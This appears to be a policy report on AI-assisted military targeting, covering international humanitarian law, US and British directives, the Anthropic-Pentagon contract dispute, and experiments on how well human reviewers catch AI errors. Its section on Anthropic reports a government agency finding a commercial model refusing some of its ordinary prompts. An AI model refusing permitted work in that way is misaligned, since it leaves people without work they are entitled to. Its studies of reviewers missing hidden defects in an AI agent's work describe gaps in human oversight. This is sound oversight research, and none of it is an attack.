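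Experienced analysts could estimate the list's error rate by reviewing a random sample without seeing any scores. The sample should cover every threshold the army used and include some people who scored below them, so that reviewers don't assume everyone is a suspect. Records of who died in the strikes could provide another check, but only if someone investigated each identity afterwards. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, relays a claim by +972 Magazine that the army recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after the program flagged them. If that is true, the army would have counted each wrongly listed person it killed as a success, and reviewers would have to use other evidence, such as employment records and relatives' testimony.

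## The law and policy that apply to machine advice

An officer who approves a target proposed by a program such as Lavender has the same legal duties as one who picked it from an analyst's notes. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three main ones:

- Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objects.
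- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, and choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm to civilians.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept that the core rules bind them as customary law. Much less law covers the software. Most government rules written specifically for military AI apply to weapons, and a program that only recommends a target is usually not a weapon.

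### Approving a recommendation

Military lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. A commander who took care but made a mistake has not broken the law just because investigators later learned more. But the test assumes that the commander used that information sensibly. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in 2003 when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general.

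Suppose a program marks a house as an enemy command post with a score of 0.9, estimates two civilian casualties next door, and recommends a 500-pound bomb. The rule of distinction requires the commander to decide whether the house is a command post, and an unchecked score is not enough to establish that. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires commanders to treat a normally civilian building as civilian. The protocol sets no percentage for doubt, so a score of 0.9 does not automatically meet or fail the standard.

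To judge proportionality, the commander has to weigh two casualties against the value of destroying this command post today, and no casualty formula supplies that value. To meet the duty to take precautions, the commander has to ask whether a drone could take another look, or whether the neighbours leave the house at a certain hour.

None of this rules out using the program. States broadly accept that people may rely on automated tools to inform these judgements, according to Blanchard and Bruun's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). States also widely accept that this reliance must have a limit, because people must keep control of targeting decisions and cannot transfer legal responsibility to a machine. Where the limit lies is still in dispute.

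Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that operators who cannot see how unreliable a program's inferences are cannot comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. As a general rule this seems too strong, since commanders have long acted on informers' reports without being able to see how they might be wrong. Intelligence staffs deal with this by grading informers on their past reports and looking for a second source. The argument is much more convincing when a commander has neither a record of the program's errors nor any independent evidence about the target.

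### Who set the deadline?

The duty to verify a target extends only to what is feasible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Suppose a program recommends 100 targets a day and earlier checks suggest that ten are wrong. An analyst who spends half an hour on each target can catch eight of the ten errors. Checking all 100 takes 50 hours of work, or five hours for ten analysts. A force that has ten analysts and can wait five hours would struggle to argue that the check is infeasible. If headquarters wants all 100 attacks within an hour, its own deadline makes the check impossible.

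Human Rights Watch argues that this kind of self-imposed pressure cannot excuse a failure to take precautions. It cites Project ASGARD, a prototype British targeting system that the army tested in Estonia in 2025 and promoted as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. It also cites the American-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of that campaign's pace.

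The argument is easy to apply when the target clearly does or does not require a quick strike, such as a missile launcher about to fire or a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years. It is harder to apply to a campaign planned around hitting the enemy faster than it can react. Commanders can reply that speed is a real military advantage and that a slower campaign might kill more people on both sides. No treaty text settles this, so Human Rights Watch's reading is an argument about the law rather than an established rule. Still, an investigator could usefully ask whether the rush in any hurried strike came from the target or from the plan.

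Human Rights Watch also argues that an attacker must be able to foresee how a capability will behave, and that forces are fielding AI before anyone can test it well enough for that. This argument applies better to weapons than to advice. A missile that selects the wrong vehicle can kill people directly, but a program that proposes the wrong vehicle causes harm only if a person accepts the proposal and acts on it, which is why Blanchard and Bruun call the risk indirect. Analysts need to predict the program's errors only if they cannot verify every proposal from other sources, for example because they have just 20 seconds.

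It can also be hard to hold anyone accountable for a mistake. According to the officers' accounts of Lavender, one group labelled the training data, officers changed the threshold, and others approved the strikes. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands" problem, and add that programs used early in the targeting cycle can obscure how a later decision was made. A commander who reasonably believed a wrong report may not be guilty of a crime, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness. The state can still be responsible for the strike, but state responsibility gives the officers who set the threshold little reason to set it carefully.

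### Whether weapons review covers software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" when it develops or acquires one. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. Lawyers usually examine what the weapon does to people, how accurate it is and whether a force can limit its effects.

The case for a weapons review of a program that lists targets rests on the words "means or method", because the program is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. A force that chooses most of its targets with one program has changed how it fights, and Human Rights Watch accordingly refers to an AI-enabled "method of warfare". An obvious objection is that maps and spreadsheets also inform attacks but do not undergo weapons reviews.

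A workable line between weapons and other military software would depend on what the software does. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental systems that connect decision support directly to fire control, so that the software can point a weapon at a target for the user. Such software is close to being part of the weapon, while a program that predicts fuel consumption is not, even though a fuel estimate may determine which attack a brigade chooses. Target lists fall between these two cases, and mistakes in them are the most likely to kill the wrong person.

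Whether a system is labeled a weapon can affect how much legal review it gets. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to units faster. Under the order, lawyers should complete a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The order covers only counter-drone equipment, but a similar rule for targeting software would give developers a reason to describe their products as advice.

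Even a full review would have to work differently for a learned model. Lowering the threshold can sharply raise the share of wrong names, so a lawyer's approval at one threshold should not carry over to a lower one. Retraining the model or using it in a new place can also change the error rate, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another. A review would therefore need to specify the model version, threshold and population it covers, and lapse when any of them changes.

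### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon's announcement of the update, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged.

Under the directive, developers must design weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Its coverage depends on who selects the target:

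| System | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention | Covered. Most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use |
| A launcher whose own software suggests targets for an operator to select | Covered as a semi-autonomous weapon, without the senior approval |
| A headquarters program that lists targets for officers to approve | Not clearly covered, because it is not itself a weapon |

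The directive could therefore cover software installed in a launcher but not the same software running on a headquarters computer. Supervised systems that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from the requirement for senior approval, and a battery like Patriot could qualify.

The phrase "appropriate levels" is vague even for weapons, and Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness has some purpose, since a crew facing a ballistic missile cannot deliberate for as long as a staff planning to bomb a bridge. But the directive sets no minimum time or information for a person who selects a target from a list, so an officer who approves a name has selected it, however little the officer knew.

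On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest version the public can read.

Analysts disagree about what a new version should do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes extending them to the software that directs drones and other weapons. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote it, argue that a definition limited to the drone or missile does not cover the place where the decision to strike is made. They also favour faster American work on autonomy.

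Their wording would not close the gap for decision support. They define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude a program that waits for an officer to approve each strike. Yet they also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that plans fuel deliveries. A new directive would have to choose between these readings or write a separate rule for advice.

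The Pentagon is also preparing for systems that need less approval. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg News reviewed an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor it. The chapter suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. In reply, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The chapter and the official's statement can both be true, because the chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice. But outsiders can't compare them, because the only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

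### A broader British rule

The British defence ministry's November 2024 directive on AI, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), applies across the armed forces and the ministry. It covers planning aids as well as targeting software. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess ethical and other risks throughout a system's life.

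A British team could not avoid JSP 936 by arguing that its program only advises, which is an advantage over Directive 3000.09. But the same rules have to fit everything from office software to target recognition, so a great deal depends on how high staff rate the risk of a given tool. JSP 936 is also internal policy, which the ministry can rewrite, and it gives a person harmed by a strike no way to enforce it.

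The United States has broad principles for military AI too, but they are less binding. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), of how teams use the tenets. The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

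Ten projects out of more than 300 can't give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are clearer. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach the guidelines, but by February 2026 it had filled three, or about one person for every hundred projects. The GAO recommended fixing the shortage but reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

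### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. One subsection, titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", requires every contract for AI services to let the department put them to "any lawful use".

This removes limits that a supplier might add beyond the law, so more depends on the law itself. An unlawful strike remains unlawful, and Directive 3000.09 adds testing and senior review for a weapon that fires without approval. For a program that ranks targets, the phrase means complying with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, where the hard questions about time and evidence are still open.

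Congress has been considering more detailed rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy. Liang describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force. The systems it covers would need to:

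- let people supervise, intervene and stop them;
- give those people adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Its duty to keep records would be especially useful for decision support, because an investigator could see which intelligence reports a program used and when an officer approved its proposal. The word "logic" will cause trouble, though, because a learned model has no written rule to record. The practical equivalent is to record the model's exact version, input, score and threshold, which would at least let an investigator rerun the case.

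The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Other senators, including Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, introduced separate bills. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

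The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the detail to the department. Neither draft is law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts in Congress about a new command for autonomous warfare, so the act still seemed unsettled in early December.

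Funding may matter as much as legal wording. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. This testing is expensive because it needs people, ranges and repeated trials, as the Air Force's planning trials showed on a small scale. A legal duty to test would have little effect if the office could afford to examine only a few systems.

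### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, an American AI company, used its contracts to try to limit what the US government could do with its language model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

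That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable at a meeting on 24 February but gave it until 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would name it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

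Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should judge the safety of the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes the Pentagon's position that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. WFMD reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement.

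If Parnell is right, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could forbid military uses of Claude, and less about what those uses should be. The Pentagon's concern has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in a crisis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice, but a military staff could not wait for a fix during a battle.

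Anthropic's argument also has merit, because its engineers had tested the model and a customer who disregards the maker's warning about an untested use takes a known risk. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession weakens the case for singling out Anthropic, but it offers little reassurance about the other models.

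The dispute produced two rulings under two laws:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Retaliation for public criticism, without a fair process or a sound basis in the law | Training restrictions into a model can count as "manipulating" it |

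The California judge, Rita Lin, stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its views. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent work the Pentagon considered authorised. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the reading of the statute.

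For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

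### What a supplier can oversee

Limits set by a supplier are a weak form of oversight, even when the supplier wins in court. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A breach would have become known only if someone inside the government or a journalist had reported it.

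The two limits also did not cover most of the advice described in this report. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used Claude with the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose munitions during the Iran campaign, which began the day after Trump's order. If an officer approved each strike, this was not autonomous warfare, so the disputed clause would have allowed it, even if Claude drew up the list of targets from which the officer chose.

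A supplier could instead promise to disclose which tasks it has tested, how often the model failed and what changed in the latest version. This would give the Pentagon's testers and lawyers something to check without giving the company a veto. It would not address the objection that a particular use is wrong even when the model works, which was part of Anthropic's case on surveillance.

The Washington ruling may discourage suppliers from going further. Language models are generally trained to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading, a refusal that blocks military work can make the model's maker a supply chain risk. Companies that want defence contracts now have a reason to remove such refusals, or at least to tell the customer about them early. Telling the customer would improve oversight, but removing the refusals without new testing would not.

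### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decision support came onto the agenda later, largely because of reports from Gaza and Ukraine. The UN General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution. States, campaigners and other groups were due to meet in Geneva in June 2026 under another resolution, 80/58, for informal exchanges where they could air proposals but not adopt binding rules.

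In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had guaranteed meaningful human control, traceability and suitable data. It also asked states to disclose how they use AI in attacks. The word "basis" would need a definition. It surely covers a program that ranks people for attack, but it may not cover one that finds vehicles in drone video for an analyst to identify. A moratorium could also do harm if the human process that replaced the program made more mistakes, and armed forces have published almost nothing that would allow a comparison. Disclosure would help people make that comparison, whatever states decide about a moratorium.

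Earlier international commitments, such as the American-led political declaration of 2023 and the statements from summits on responsible military AI, are not binding. Human Rights Watch argues that their language of "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have.

Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no special approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on what states are politically willing to do. They recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process, and that they apply lessons about human control from the weapons talks.

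States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, where the diplomats and experts already know the subject. But those talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result, and a wider agenda would give it more to object to. Several military powers, including the United States and Russia, have resisted a new treaty on these weapons and argue that existing law is enough. They would probably say the same about software that leaves the formal decision to a person.

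A separate process could cover the whole targeting cycle, from the first target list to the damage assessment, whereas autonomous weapons matter mainly at the moment of attack. It would need money and staff, and states would have to agree on what to include, since decision support ranges from supply forecasts to lists of people. Blanchard and Bruun limit their study to targeting because of the risk, and the new process could do the same.

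Taking no special approach to advisory systems is the easiest option, and the law on attacks would still apply. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that an advisory system can become an autonomous weapon in practice when its operator passively approves what it recommends. A treaty that covered only machines that select and attack targets by themselves would let a state avoid its limits by having a person press a button every 20 seconds to approve the machine's recommendations.

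## When human review catches a machine's mistakes

Laws and directives that require a person to approve a machine's recommendation don't ensure that the person will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how often people notice, using simulated security tasks with members of the public and, more recently, officer cadets. The results suggest that people resist bad advice much better when they have something to check it against.

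### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. In ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

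Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew least about AI changed their answer after 20% of its recommendations. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. But these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate isn't always better. Many participants could also barely do the task, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5.

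In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the survey group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group when they count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for age, practice scores and other differences.

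The researchers think military education may explain the gap but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against 52% for the public. They paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, changing their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The young public hardly distinguished between the two.

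Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180, and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, in some 262 trials. The researchers report 516, which suggests that they included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, anyone who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed was counted as rejecting good advice. The gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more reliable, since the researchers counted both groups the same way.

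### When there is nothing to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone-strike experiments in which people could not check a machine's advice. One had 135 participants in a laboratory and the other had 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it was, with no time limit. A robot that had warned them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

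When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58% of their answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% after a disagreement in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second.

The comparison with West Point is rough because the people and tasks differ, but the cadets could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, which helped in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already answered, with no time limit, before they saw the advice, and most still gave way to it. Thinking longer probably helps little if the picture no longer contains the answer.

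Some decisions have no factually correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command-post simulation. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and human advisers had almost the same influence.

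No group answered three times without advice, so some of these changes may have happened because people reconsidered rather than because of the advice. Still, a commander who weighs civilian harm against military advantage makes a similar judgement, and could be swayed by whichever consideration the software presents last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together.

People who miss an error often don't realise it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect, and many remained highly confident after missing one. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but seeing a failure seems to make people more alert only briefly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 36-person experiment,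 possibly the same one, in which people missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

A clearer display may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

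### Ten times the volume

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on the machine, the reviewer and the volume of work:

errors left = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Headquarters then asks for ten times as many, and the hurried reviewer catches only 30%:

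| | 1,000 recommendations | 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Caught | 40 | 150 |
| Left | 10 | 350 |

The machine is no worse than before. If the reviewer had still caught 80%, 100 errors would be left, so poorer checking accounts for the other 250. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that an organisation sees only the errors it catches. In this example the number caught rises from 40 to 150, and headquarters might conclude that its reviewers had improved.

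The 30% figure is invented, but some decline is likely. A team with 100 hours for review has six minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations and 36 seconds for each of 10,000. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and fewer of those patents were valid. Armed forces would have to measure the effect for themselves, since reviewing targets is very different work.

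### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Software blocks approval until a set time has passed | Fewer recommendations checked per shift |
| Independent evidence | A reviewer confirms the advice from a source the program did not use | Drones, analysts and time |
| Planted errors | Testers add known mistakes and count how many reviewers catch | Reviewers' time, and the risk that someone acts on a fake |
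| Records of rejections | Reviewers log each refusal with the reason | A little typing, plus later analysis |
| Repeated runs | Staff ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Computing time, and checking the differences |
| Retesting after updates | Testers run the new version on cases with known answers | Slower updates, and work to establish the answers |
| Authority to stop use | A named officer can suspend the program | Losing the tool, perhaps in the middle of a battle |

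A minimum review time is the easiest of these to write into software, and probably the weakest on its own. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but they may have spent longer because they found it. Legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), expects time restrictions and similar safeguards to help but considers them "unlikely to be sufficient". Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes basing the standard on the time a person needs to make a real legal assessment. In practice, that limits how many recommendations each person can review. At six minutes each, one reviewer can check 80 in an eight-hour shift, so 10,000 would take 125 shifts.

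The case for giving reviewers independent evidence is stronger. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked 25 defective drafts at each limit on how many facts it could look up. It caught none of the defects by reading alone, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may catch more by reading alone because they can draw on experience.

Under the reviewer's instructions, a look-up counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Nine look-ups therefore take 27 minutes, and checking everything saves time if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong. A military staff can't measure the harm of a wrongful strike in hours, but the comparison shows why it might check every building proposed as a target and only a sample of fuel forecasts. Independent evidence can be hard to identify, though. An analyst may "confirm" a target from a source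 the program has already used, much as a second Patriot battery may have repeated the first one's error in 2003.

Testers can measure how well review works by planting errors. Suppose they add 20 known mistakes to 1,000 recommendations and the reviewers catch 16, or 80%. With only 20 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the reviewers also catch 40 real errors, the best guess is that there were 50 and the reviewers missed ten.

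Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. Testers who plant only wrong coordinates may overrate their reviewers, so they should also remove information, such as a report that families have moved into a building. They should do this in exercises or on a copy of the live target list, so that no fake target can be attacked.

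Records of rejections are easy to keep but also easy to misread. Very few rejections may mean that officers are approving advice without checking it or that the program is better than expected, and planted errors can help show which. Commanders shouldn't set a quota for rejections, because officers could meet it by refusing good advice. The log should also record who made each decision and why. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If each review takes six minutes and the cycle has four stages, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 400 hours. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, wants records that support independent review as well as internal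 record-keeping.

Repeated runs can show how much a language model's answers vary, but not whether it makes the same mistake every time. Litvak's pooled result shows that using several different models helps more. But he did not measure false alarms, and someone has to check every problem listed in the models' output.

Retesting needs more cases than a busy unit may have. If an update doubles a program's error rate from 5 to 10%, a test on 100 cases will find about five extra errors, which could easily be chance. A test on 1,000 cases will find about 50, which is unlikely to be chance. Retesting also has to measure more than overall accuracy, because systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had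 to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Little direct evidence supports giving people the authority to stop using a program, but the other checks achieve much less without it. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that an operator must be free to dismiss any recommendation, even one with a high confidence score, because of the context or a "gut feeling". Someone also has to be able to suspend the whole program when testing finds too many errors. A rule agreed beforehand, such as suspending it if a blind sample of 100 contains more than ten mistakes, would make this easier for a junior officer. The staff must then be able to work without the program. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode people's skills, so units would need to practise without it.

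### An Australian draft for a 90-second decision

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, has published draft procedures for a commander with very little time. In its scenario, an ally's program recommends a target at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have studied activity around the target for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The article offers five procedures for units to adapt and try:

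1. The operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model's identity and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each by name.
2. Staff flag the recommendation if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model was recently updated. The flag adds paperwork and can trigger a later review, but does not stop the strike.
3. A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk, within a maximum delay.
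4. The legal officer asks five questions, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
5. After the strike, the unit records the model, score, evidence and flags, and sends the record up for wider review.

The legal officer's opening question is probably the most valuable part, because people's performance seems to depend heavily on having other evidence. The flags may help too, since West Point cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing. Reading out "0.94" could backfire by making the score more persuasive, unless someone has checked how often such scores are right.

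Five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer, which is enough time to confirm that somebody has done a check but not to do one. For urgent cases, the article suggests a shorter checklist that the commander signs. It reports no trials, but a unit could run one by planting errors in an exercise and giving the five-question script to only half the teams.

The article also wants the Australian defence department to say when updating, retraining or replacing a model requires a new legal review.

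### The case for speed

Slowing down can also kill people. Suppose officers see what looks like a missile launcher preparing to fire. There is a 5% chance that it is a civilian truck, in which case a strike would kill ten civilians. A five-minute check would catch 80% of such mistakes, but would give a real launcher a 50% chance to fire first and kill ten people. On average:

deaths the check prevents = 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4

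deaths the delay causes = 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.75

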